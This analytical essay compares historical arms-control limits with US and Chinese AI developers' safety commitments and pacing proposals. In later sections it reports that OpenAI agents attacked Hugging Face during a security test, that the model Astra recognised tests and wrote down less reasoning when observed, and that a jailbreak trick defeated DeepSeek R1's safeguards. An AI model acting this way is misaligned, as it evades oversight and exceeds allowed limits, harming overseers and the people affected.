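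By late September, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was saying that US-Russian arms-control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable for it and announced no arms-control talks. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force any country to comply (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

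### Four causes and their remedies

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* uses two of these cases to argue that the United States should talk to China about AI but sign no agreement. Japan left the naval treaty openly, while the Soviet Union stayed in the biological convention and cheated. The paper attributes both failures to the difficulty of verification and how little states lose by defecting, and argues that both problems are severe for AI.

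The argument works for the biological convention but not for the naval treaty. Japan cheated on cruisers, but the treaty ended because Japan gave written notice, which better inspection would not have prevented. R Street Institute also says Japan's departure left its former partners constrained, but the notice ended the treaty for every member. Britain, the United States and France did accept new limits on battleships in 1936, but a clause let them build larger ones if a country outside the agreement did, and they used it in 1938.

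A change of interest calls for warning, so that the others are not caught unprepared. The warning has varied a great deal:

| Limit | Terms for leaving | What happened | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington naval treaty | Two years' notice, no reason needed | Japan gave notice in 1934 | Two years |
| Test moratorium | None agreed | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 | Two days |
| ABM Treaty | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events | The United States left in 2002 | Six months |
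| Biological Weapons Convention | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | The Soviet Union stayed in and cheated | None |
| New START | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Russia suspended in 2023; the treaty expired in 2026 | None for the suspension; five years for the expiry |

Finke recommends a notice period of four months for a treaty limiting the computing power used to train AI, because the fastest construction of a large data centre has taken about that long. Notice should indeed last at least as long as the other states need to catch up, but four months is long enough only if the departing state starts building when it gives notice. If it already had the chips and the buildings, as the Soviet Union had its test devices ready in 1961, it could be training a larger model within days.

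If a state outside an agreement builds up its forces, the limit may no longer protect the members, even if they all want to keep it. France could have joined the talks in Geneva, and China could join a successor to New START, but each would have been asked to accept a permanent disadvantage. Japan came to resent its three-fifths ratio for this reason. If a treaty instead gave a smaller power the right to catch up, the larger ones might not sign. An escape clause like the one of 1936 lets members match an outsider's build-up without having to bring the outsider in or end the agreement, but it also gives them a ready excuse to exceed the limit.

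A limit can become useless even if everyone obeys it, because states can switch to something it doesn't cover. Once a treaty limited battleships, navies built cruisers instead, and after SALT I froze the number of missile launchers, both superpowers put more warheads on each missile. Finke concedes that a cap on computing power would not stop progress in AI, because better algorithms and training data would continue to improve the models. Negotiators can extend a limit to cover the substitute, as they did with cruisers in London in 1930, but that took eight years.

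Only concealment is mainly a problem of verification, and inspectors are not the only remedy for it. Satellites, intercepted messages and an anthrax outbreak had given Western governments grounds for suspicion for ten years before a former insider gave them details of the programme. A treaty could make such disclosures more likely by protecting people who report violations and offering them refuge. It can do much less when a government learns of a breach but decides, as Washington and London did in 1990, that other business with the offender is more important.

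## Where restraint between enemies and rivals has lasted

Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union all held large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War but, apart from a few disputed incidents, did not use it on enemy troops in Europe. They held back even though limits are hardest to keep in war, when the two sides have no trade or goodwill left to lose, inspectors can't get in, and each government is trying to destroy the other's army.

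### Poison gas in the Second World War

Governments had already tried to ban gas at The Hague in 1899, when they promised not to fire projectiles filled with it. In 1915 the German army opened canisters of chlorine and let the wind carry it to the Allied trenches. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that the 1899 text did not cover this method. Both sides then used gas until the armistice, killing about 90,000 soldiers.

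The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned all use of gas in war, though states could still make and store it. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the protocol would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it, so in effect they promised only not to use gas first. The United States and Japan signed but did not ratify.

After that, governments used gas against people who could not retaliate with it. Italy dropped mustard gas on Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had accepted the protocol. Japan used gas against Chinese troops from 1937. Germany murdered Jews and other prisoners in gas chambers but, as Scharre and Lamberth note, never used gas against a power that could retaliate in kind.

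The Allies threatened to retaliate if their enemies used gas. In May 1942 Churchill announced that if Germany used gas on the Soviet army, Britain would use it against military targets all over Germany. Roosevelt gave Japan a similar warning a month later. To make such threats believable, the Allies had to keep gas near the front. In December 1943 German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. The gas killed more than 80 Allied servicemen and an unknown number of civilians.

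Germany also had tabun, a nerve agent far deadlier than anything the Allies possessed. In May 1943 Otto Ambros, a chemist at IG Farben, told Hitler that the Allies could probably make it too. They did not in fact have it. By some accounts, German chemists had noticed that American journals no longer discussed related compounds, but the Americans were only keeping insecticide research secret. That silence may have helped to keep tabun out of use, although the silence about fission had encouraged Flerov to press for a bomb.

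Fear of retaliation only partly explains why Britain and the United States did not use gas in the Second World War. In June 1940 Britain prepared to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed, whether or not they had used gas first. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military staff for a cold-blooded assessment of gassing Germany. They advised against it because gas would slow the Allied armies in France and invite retaliation against British cities. In 1945 American planners considered using gas in Japan, which could hardly have retaliated, but the United States did not use it.

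Soldiers on both sides may also have preferred a small risk of a gas attack to a battlefield where both armies used gas regularly, as Morrow (2016) suggests. If so, the two sides were not in a prisoner's dilemma. Retaliating with gas would have left both worse off than tolerating an occasional attack, so the limit could survive a single violation.

### Why submarines and bombers were different

In 1939 Britain and Germany refrained from using gas, bombing cities or sinking merchant ships without warning. Only the limit on gas survived. Legro (1997), in *Which norms matter?*, uses this contrast to test what makes restraint last.

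Under a treaty protocol signed in London in 1936, a submarine could not normally sink a merchant ship until the crew and passengers were safe. Britain, Germany, the United States and Japan accepted it. On 3 September 1939 a German submarine sank the British liner *Athenia*, apparently mistaking it for an armed ship. Germany then loosened its rules step by step, and by August 1940 its submarines were sinking ships on sight in a wide zone around Britain. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

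No treaty of this kind covered bombing. When the war began, Roosevelt appealed to both sides to spare civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. In May 1940 Britain began bombing industry in the Ruhr. In August German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and in September the German air force shifted its attacks to London.

National interest only partly explains this pattern. If it were the whole explanation, a government would keep a limit when it expected to be worse off without it, which fits gas fairly well. But Britain began bombing German industry although its leaders thought Germany had the stronger air force. Germany attacked shipping even though it had started the war with 57 submarines, far too few to blockade Britain, and such attacks risked bringing in the United States, as they had in 1917.

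Legal norms explain the record no better. If clear rules with wide support restrain states, the submarine limit should have lasted about as long as the ban on gas, but it broke down within a year. Only bombing, which had the weakest rule, fits this explanation.

Legro's own explanation is the culture of military organisations, meaning their settled beliefs about how to fight. The German navy saw submarines as a weapon against trade. The British navy saw them mainly as support for the battle fleet, and it kept to the rules longer. The Royal Air Force had been planning to bomb an enemy's homeland since the 1920s. Neither side's army was attached to gas. German generals in particular wanted to move quickly, and gas slows attackers, who have to cross poisoned ground in masks.

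Legro's explanation fits the cases better than the other two, though not perfectly. The German air force had trained mostly to support the army, but it still bombed London. An army's culture is also hard to separate from its interests. If generals disliked gas because it was of little use to them, his explanation partly repeats the one based on national interest.

Scharre and Lamberth explain the same pattern differently. The ban on gas was total, while the other two limits allowed some attacks and forbade others. A small submarine had no room for a merchant ship's crew and was in danger if it surfaced near an armed ship. A bomber crew flying at night in 1940 could rarely hit a factory without hitting houses. In practice, crews could not make the distinctions the rules required. Their explanation is at least as convincing as the argument from culture, but we cannot decide between the two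 by comparing three weapons in one war.

### The test ban of 1963

In August 1963, less than two years after their moratorium on nuclear tests collapsed, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that has lasted ever since. It bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty succeeded largely because it did not cover underground tests. By early that year, the dispute over inspections had narrowed to the number of annual visits. The Americans wanted seven, the Soviets offered three, and neither would move further. Once the two sides agreed to leave out underground tests, they no longer needed the visits, and the final talks in Moscow took less than two weeks.

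Each side could detect the banned tests from outside the other's territory. A nuclear explosion in the air sends out pressure waves, and its radioactive debris drifts around the world, so aircraft can collect it on filters. The Americans discovered the first Soviet bomb this way in 1949. They launched their first satellites for detecting tests in space a week after the treaty took effect.

The two governments also had more reason to agree than they had in 1961. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both, and voters in the West worried about radioactive strontium in milk and children's teeth.

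The two superpowers' weapons laboratories gave up little under the treaty. The American military chiefs supported it on condition that underground testing continue at full strength, and the two countries went on to explode well over a thousand more devices. The treaty was therefore shallow, in Downs and colleagues' sense, as a limit on the arms race, but it was much deeper as a limit on fallout. Both countries had recently held large series of tests in the open air, which they have never resumed.

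France and China refused to join. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The Soviet government, which had used French tests as an excuse in 1961, now put up with dozens of tests by the two outsiders. An outsider's actions probably matter most when a member already wants to leave the agreement.

### Scientists who met during the Cold War

Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, Szilard among them, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957 to discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. They were responding to an appeal by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein. The Pugwash conferences became the best known of several regular meetings between Soviet and Western scientists.

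The Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's Central Committee chose the Soviet members, and the head of the first delegation, Alexander Topchiev, was a senior official of the Academy. Sakharov could not travel abroad until 1988. Those who attended could not make promises against their government's wishes, but they could report to it and sometimes advise it, which most of the people who met their enemies during the First World War could not do.

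Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), credits these contacts with influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces. Missile defence is one of his better cases. Soviet leaders saw nothing wrong with it in the mid-1960s, and as late as 1967 the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, told President Johnson that defensive weapons were moral and offensive ones immoral. American scientists had been telling their Soviet colleagues since about 1964 that defences would only lead the other side to build more missiles. Some of those colleagues took up the argument in Moscow, and in 1972 the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty.

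The scientists' part in the 1963 test ban is harder to assess. At a Pugwash meeting in London in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic earthquake detectors, which would reduce the need for inspectors. Khrushchev included three such stations in an offer to Kennedy that December. But the treaty didn't use them, because it didn't ban underground tests, which the stations were meant to detect.

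Informal talks could also mislead. Khrushchev had apparently gathered from conversations between Americans and his own officials that the United States would accept about three inspections a year. When the Americans asked for eight to ten, he felt deceived.

The main objection to Evangelista is that the scientists succeeded only when a Soviet leader already wanted what they proposed. Sakharov's career seems to bear this out. Khrushchev dismissed his advice on testing in 1961, and Leonid Brezhnev's government banished him to Gorky in 1980. In February 1987, a few weeks after Mikhail Gorbachev had let him return, Sakharov told a forum in Moscow that the Soviet Union should stop making missile cuts depend on limits to American missile defence. Two weeks later Gorbachev dropped that condition for medium-range missiles. Sakharov was making his case more freely than in 1961, but the change of leader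 was the larger difference.

Evangelista accepts much of this. He argues that in a state as centralised as the Soviet Union, outsiders had few ways to influence policy, but an idea that reached the leader could be adopted quickly. A leader who wants to end an arms race also has to choose how. In 1985 Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests, and the next year he let American seismologists from a private environmental group set up instruments near the main Soviet test site. He could not have done this without scientists on both sides who knew and trusted one another. But the United States kept testing, and in February 1987 the Soviet Union resumed. Contacts between scientists seem to have helped willing governments work out the terms of a limit, but they did not make an unwilling government accept one.

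### How chemical firms came to accept a ban

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFC makers had fought regulation for years, but in 1986 the American industry's lobby accepted international limits, and in 1988 DuPont, the largest producer, said it would stop making CFCs altogether. DuPont expected to sell substitutes, which cost more and so would sell only if the law restricted CFCs everywhere.

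The protocol also penalized countries that stayed out. Members banned CFC imports from them, and later CFC exports to them. This kept those countries from taking over the trade that members had given up, as Chinese vitamin makers had done when the B6 cartel kept its prices high. China and India joined after richer members set up a fund in 1990 to help pay for the switch away from CFCs.

Cheating did occur later. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. A year later, they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement and emissions fell. As with the test ban, scientists outside the country could detect the breach by sampling the air.

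### What studies of many cases find

James Morrow has compiled the largest record of how enemies behave in war, which can show how often restraint holds in a way that single cases cannot. It covers every war between states from the Boxer Rebellion in 1899 to the Gulf War of 1991, according to New Rambler Review's *Gaming the Laws of War*. Morrow divides each war into pairs of enemies and grades how each side treated the other on nine issues, such as prisoners, civilians and chemical weapons. *Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo, 2006) records five things about each side's conduct, including how good the evidence was, and combines them into one measure.

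Morrow (2009) reports in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* that states have mostly kept the treaties on chemical weapons, mostly broken the limits on attacking civilians, and treated prisoners well in some wars and terribly in others. In *Assessing Variation across Issues*, Morrow (2014) relates these differences to how much scope individuals have to break the rules on their own. A general can lock up gas shells but can't lock up every rifle that a soldier could use to shoot a prisoner. A limit on the largest AI training runs would be more like the limit on gas, since few people can start such a run.

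Violations also tend to come early in a war, according to *Order within anarchy*, a book based on the same research. This fits the submarine and bombing limits, which were both gone within a year.

Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, finds that each side's conduct follows the other's more closely when both have ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies are also more likely to comply with a treaty if they have ratified it, but other states are not. Morrow argues that a public treaty lets each side know what to expect of the other, and that the threat of a reply in kind enforces it. If these findings carry over to peacetime agreements, an American president could learn little about China's intentions from its ratification alone.

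German treatment of prisoners in the Second World War shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a treaty. Germany, Britain and the United States had all ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners of war, and about 4% of the British and American soldiers in German hands died. The Soviet Union hadn't ratified it, and more than half of the roughly 5.7 million Soviet prisoners died. Joint ratification may explain part of the gap, but Hitler's government also regarded Slavs as inferior and planned its eastern war as one of annihilation, so Soviet ratification would probably not have saved most of the Soviet prisoners who died.

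Two enemies can also match each other's conduct closely without showing restraint, as when both kill their prisoners. And because states choose which treaties to ratify, those that ratify a treaty may be the ones that would have behaved better anyway, much as Downs and colleagues argue about arms control.

Scharre and Lamberth look at attempts to limit particular weapons, from ancient bans on poison to treaties on land mines and cluster munitions. They count an attempt as a success if it restrained what states did, even for a time. They conclude that success depends most on a weapon's military value, weighed against how horrible or destabilising it seems. Limits also have to be practical, and those that last tend to be simple, possible to obey in battle, verifiable in some way, and dependent on the cooperation of only a few states.

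The ban on blinding lasers meets most of these conditions. It forbids only lasers designed to blind permanently, so armies can still dazzle an enemy temporarily. The agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union had far more complicated rules, but they involved only two states and mostly applied in peacetime.

Unlike Morrow, Scharre and Lamberth find that an agreement's legal status has little or no effect on whether it succeeds. They mention informal arrangements that states have kept, such as the Australia Group's controls on exports that could help make chemical weapons, and binding treaties that states broke in both world wars. Both studies still treat reciprocity as the main reason restraint holds, so they disagree less than they seem to. Morrow compares pairs of enemies who had and had not ratified a given treaty, while Scharre and Lamberth compare very different weapons,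 so the effect of signing a treaty is easily hidden by larger differences between the cases. Scharre and Lamberth also drew their conditions for success from the same history those conditions are supposed to explain, and nobody has tested the conditions on other cases.

### When inspection gives too much away

The test ban used no inspectors. Where a limit requires them, they may learn more than whether the other side is complying. A state that opens its bases to prove it has no forbidden weapons also shows its enemy how to attack those bases. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this risk is the main obstacle to arms control.

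In the model, one state can secretly arm and a second can watch it. Suppose the two divide something worth 1 each round, and each values the next round at 0.9 times the current one, so all the rounds together are worth 10. If they fought now, the watching state would get 6, the first state would get 3, and the war would destroy the remaining 1. The first state can give up 0.1 per round to try to build a new weapon, with a 30% chance of success each round. Once it has the weapon, a war would bring it 6 instead of 3.

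With these invented numbers, a deal holds only if the watching state has at least a 70% chance of detecting an attempt before it succeeds. If each attempt has a 35% chance of success, the required chance of detection rises to 91%. A technology that a state can develop quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

Satellites and spies may be able to reach 70%, in which case there is no difficulty. If only inspectors can reach it, what else they learn could still prevent a deal. At a 30% chance of success, the deal fails once that information raises the watching state's expected result in a war from 6 to more than about 6.2, because the two states together then want more than the 10 available. A small military advantage from inspection can therefore prevent a deal that would save both sides the losses of a war.

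Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three sets of negotiations. The first is between the United States and Iraq. Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The most contested sites were Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that had hidden the weapons programmes and also ran his personal security. Saddam had reason to fear inspections, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons. Coe and Vaynman think that inspections that didn't endanger Saddam would have prevented the 2003 war. That is a strong claim, because by then many in Washington also wanted him gone for other reasons.

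Between the world wars, the great powers agreed on limits for battleships, which spies and newspapers could count, but not for armies or air forces. France wanted inspections of land and air forces. British ministers feared that inspectors would reveal how few supplies Britain had, and that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

The third set, from the Cold War, includes a case where negotiators agreed on inspections that both sides could accept. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on land-based medium-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept such visits to their own factories either. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 allowed much narrower inspections. At the Soviet missile factory, inspectors could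 use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was a banned type without learning the design of a permitted one. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile from 2008 onwards, and withdrew in 2019.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share makes the cases important, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending better inspections could have prevented. The model also implies that without the risk to secrets, two states would always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Japan left the naval treaty even though everyone could count its battleships, which counts against this as a general rule.

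Coe and Vaynman suggest using a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying, but both sides have to believe that the inspector is honest and that no spy has infiltrated the inspection. Better sensors help by reducing the need to enter the other side's sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, so governments have often found a tolerable compromise. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can also make an agreement possible, because rivals that had expected each other to cheat may then risk a deal with intensive verification. This fits the INF Treaty under Gorbachev.

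### Conditions and exceptions

Every condition that seems to explain why one limit lasted has at least one case against it:

| Condition | Cases in its favour | Cases against it |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy can reply in kind | Germany and the Allies did not use gas on each other | Britain and Germany could both reply to bombing, and bombed each other's cities |
| The armed forces have little use for the weapon | Armies had not built their plans around gas | Both superpowers had recently deployed the missiles they gave up in the INF Treaty |
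| The ban is total | Gas; blinding lasers | The Soviet Union secretly broke the total ban on biological weapons; the 1963 test ban is partial and has lasted |
| Outsiders can see a breach | The 1963 test ban; CFCs | The Soviet Union ended the 1958–61 moratorium with tests that nobody could miss |
| Inspectors can check without learning other secrets | The INF Treaty, while inspections lasted | New START had agreed inspections, and Russia still suspended it |
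| A substitute is available | Underground tests; replacements for CFCs | Navies built cruisers in place of battleships, and the race continued |
| Few states have to agree | The ABM and INF treaties | Only three states took part in the moratorium, and it failed; nearly every state joined the Montreal Protocol |
| Both sides have ratified | Prisoners of war held by Germany and the Western Allies | Britain and Germany had both accepted the submarine rules; the United States and Japan had not ratified the gas protocol, yet the United States did not use gas |
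| Outsiders pay a price | The Montreal Protocol's trade bans | France and China paid no penalty under the test ban, and it held |
| Influential scientists meet | The ABM Treaty | Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government expanded its biological weapons programme |
| The leader wants the limit | The INF Treaty under Gorbachev | Churchill was ready to use gas in 1944, and his military staff advised against it |

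## What American and Chinese AI developers have promised and done

The nearest thing to a promise shared by American and Chinese AI developers is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Beijing company Zhipu. Four more companies joined later, including the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.AI. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Moonshot are not among the twenty.

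Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a model's risk of severe harm would be intolerable, and explain how the company would stay below them. If the company could not, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Read literally, this is a promise to stop, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own models. Two companies can therefore both keep the promise while one builds a model that the other would have abandoned. Nobody inspects the signatories or penalises a breach.

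METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, all of them in the Seoul group. The eight signatories without one included all three Chinese firms. If nationality had nothing to do with it, the chance of this would be about 5%. This suggests that nationality may have mattered, but the Chinese signatories were also smaller than most of the others, and a shortage of staff could explain the gap as well as bad faith could.

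The American frameworks have gained some legal force. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. They can still change it if they publish their reasons.

### Promises made in China

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a separate set of safety commitments through their industry's alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data, be more open about their practices and study the risks of advanced AI. They did not promise to stop at any threshold. This is a shallow agreement in Downs and colleagues' terms, because a careful company would do most of it anyway.

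The evidence of compliance is thin and mixed. DeepSeek included safety tests of its R1 model in a paper in *Nature* in September 2025. The same month, the American testing centre CAISI reported that a newer version of R1 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI is part of the rival government, but the gap is too large to be explained by a biased choice of test. The result doesn't show that DeepSeek broke its promise, because the company had promised to test its models but had not promised any particular score.

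A group of scientists, including some from both countries, has agreed on bolder limits. In March 2024 the group, which included Yoshua Bengio, from Canada, and Andrew Yao, of Tsinghua University, met in Beijing and drew up a list of red lines. One is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI is starting to build the next generation of AI across the industry, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The scientists did not define how much human approval is enough, so it is unclear whether any company has crossed their line. Most of them also have no authority over the companies that would have to observe it.

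### Promises that depend on a rival

Some developers have made their own limits depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, treats this as building competitive pressure into the rules. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not add meaningfully to the overall danger.

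The clause applies to competitors from any country, so a Chinese release could lead an American company to loosen its limits. An open-weight model would be the most likely trigger, since its safeguards are the easiest to remove.

Anthropic used to promise in its policy that it would pause if its safeguards were not ready for a dangerous model. A footnote let the company lower those safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Seoul promise had no exception for a company that is behind.

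OpenAI's condition depends on what a rival does. If every developer had the same clause, all of them would stay bound as long as none released a dangerous model first, as in an assurance game. Anthropic's depends on its own place in the race. If two companies each promised to pause only while they had a significant lead, at most one would be bound at a time. Neither would have to pause when they were level, which is when a pause would matter most.

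In both cases the company that made the promise decides whether the condition holds. The socialist parties of 1914 had the same freedom to decide whether their countries were under attack. OpenAI's duty to announce a change is an improvement, since others can at least dispute the reason. But a developer in Beijing would still learn of the decision from OpenAI's press release, with no chance to show that its own model was safer than OpenAI believed.

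### The letter of July 2026

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government for help but did not promise to slow anything down themselves. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together (thezvi reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). thezvi thinks so many people signed because the wording did not require them to say that the time to slow down had come, or how bad they thought the danger was.

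Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the letter, wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive, Axios reported. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panic, according to The Decoder. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, and Fist and Khan note in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the letter from their official accounts.

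akrolsmir's copy of the signatory list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), dates from 28 July, the day the letter appeared. It has 1,134 entries. Of these, 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta, which leaves 18. At least ten of the 18 worked for Thinking Machines, Microsoft, Amazon or a company called Inherent, so employees of Chinese developers can have made up no more than eight. The total later passed 1,300, with people from every leading American developer. A researcher in Hangzhou had little reason to sign a request to the American government, and signing might have been risky.

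### Amodei's essay and the American lead

Amodei saw little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he gives two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. One is recursive self-improvement. The other is a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents that were supposed to be taking a security test. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

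The American lead over China limits how far his plan can go, so he wants to keep that lead "as large as possible", as he writes in a passage that Qian quotes. He therefore combines pacing at home with tighter controls on chips and on copying American models.

The limit assumes that Chinese developers would carry on at full speed. A short calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose the lead is L months, the Americans slow to a fraction u of their present speed, and the Chinese continue at a fraction c. The Chinese catch up after L/(c − u) months. By then the Americans have put off their own progress by

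(1 − u) × L/(c − u)

months. If c is 1, this comes to exactly L, however gently or sharply the Americans brake. With a lead of seven months and American progress at half speed, the results are:

| Chinese speed | Months until the Chinese catch up | Months of delay gained for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 | 7 |
| 75% | 28 | 14 |
| 60% | 70 | 35 |

Without any agreement, Chinese progress would have to slow to between 79% and 65% of its present speed to provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for.

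That could happen if Chinese developers depend heavily on American ones. ChinaTalk compares them to cyclists who ride behind the leader to save effort. The Chinese developers learn which methods work before using scarce computing power on them, buy cheaper versions of the same training materials, and pick up ideas from blog posts and gossip. Some of what they learn may come from spies. Nobody has measured c, and it might rise again if Beijing responded to an American slowdown by giving Chinese companies more money and chips.

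### The American replies

Altman agreed with Amodei within hours and said OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. President Trump refused, and Alberto quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins."

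In his November essay, Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. He also proposes a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

According to Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, both executives later wrote that their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said this had hurt OpenAI's competitive position. OpenAI did stop its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Rodriguez calls the pause expensive and admirable, but she also reports that Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote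 down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. She adds that OpenAI released the model after outside testers told the company they could not tell whether it was safe.

American developers have held back briefly, each by its own decision. None has shown that it would accept a limit on its release date when its evaluators remain unsure.

### The Chinese releases in September

While American executives were discussing a slowdown, Chinese developers released 16 models in one month, led by DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The count is weak evidence that Chinese firms have little interest in pacing, although NDTV Profit, which relays it from Nikkei Asia, interprets it that way. A company that releases a model in September made most of the decisions months earlier, and Amodei had not asked Chinese developers for a promise, so they had not refused one. They also had no financial incentive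 to wait. Moonshot had just closed a funding round that valued it at about $50 billion, and DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion.

A blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, is a better guide to opinion inside a Chinese developer. Zhang (2026) translates it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu writes the low-level code that makes models run fast, and he expects AI to match him at it within a year. He doesn't look forward to this. He has no say in whether his company races, but his reasoning is that of the prisoner's dilemma. If he stopped working, he writes, other companies would build the same thing and end his career anyway, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too."

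Liu also explains why he would rather race than trust the Americans to lead. He fears that a few companies will control the best AI and everyone else will have only weak versions. He thinks open and cheap models are the best protection against that, and he does not trust OpenAI or Anthropic to supply them. He compares Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Liu wants to publish everything, whereas Szilard's fear of Hitler led him to propose withholding results.

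The post was personal, and DeepSeek neither endorsed it nor asked him to take it down. Prominent Chinese outlets covered it sympathetically, and readers in China's online technology forums overwhelmingly sided with him. This worries Zhang because these readers are the Chinese with the closest contact to American AI researchers, and many are concluding that only hostility to China motivates the Americans.

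### The case against pacing, as Chinese critics put it

The day after the essay appeared, Xiang Ligang, a veteran technology commentator, said in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* that Amodei was contradicting himself. Amodei grants that a global slowdown needs China's cooperation, but in the same essay he asks for restrictions that would slow China down and widen the American lead over the next three to five years. The state-run China Daily objected to the procedure, according to extracts in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. It said that three American companies had drafted the membership rules before deciding whom to invite, and that a safety framework without China "is not quite global".

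Xiang's charge of contradiction is hard to dismiss. Amodei believes that Chinese leadership in AI would be a grave danger, so he can answer that a long lead makes slowing down safe. This position is consistent, but it gives China no reason to take part. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, the leader waits until the follower has caught up, and then both advance together. Amodei wants the leader to slow down but stay ahead. A Chinese developer that accepted would be agreeing to remain second, much as Japan did in 1922, but Japan got a promise about Guam and the Philippines in exchange.

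Other critics point to commercial motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the *Global Times* that Amodei wants to protect Anthropic from Chinese open models, which compete with its closed ones on price and performance. Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, argued that a company becomes strategic infrastructure if it persuades its government that AI will decide the future of civilisation, and that its valuation rises with its importance. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) adds that the companies calling for a slowdown were meanwhile acquiring computing power, launching models and preparing to sell shares to the public.

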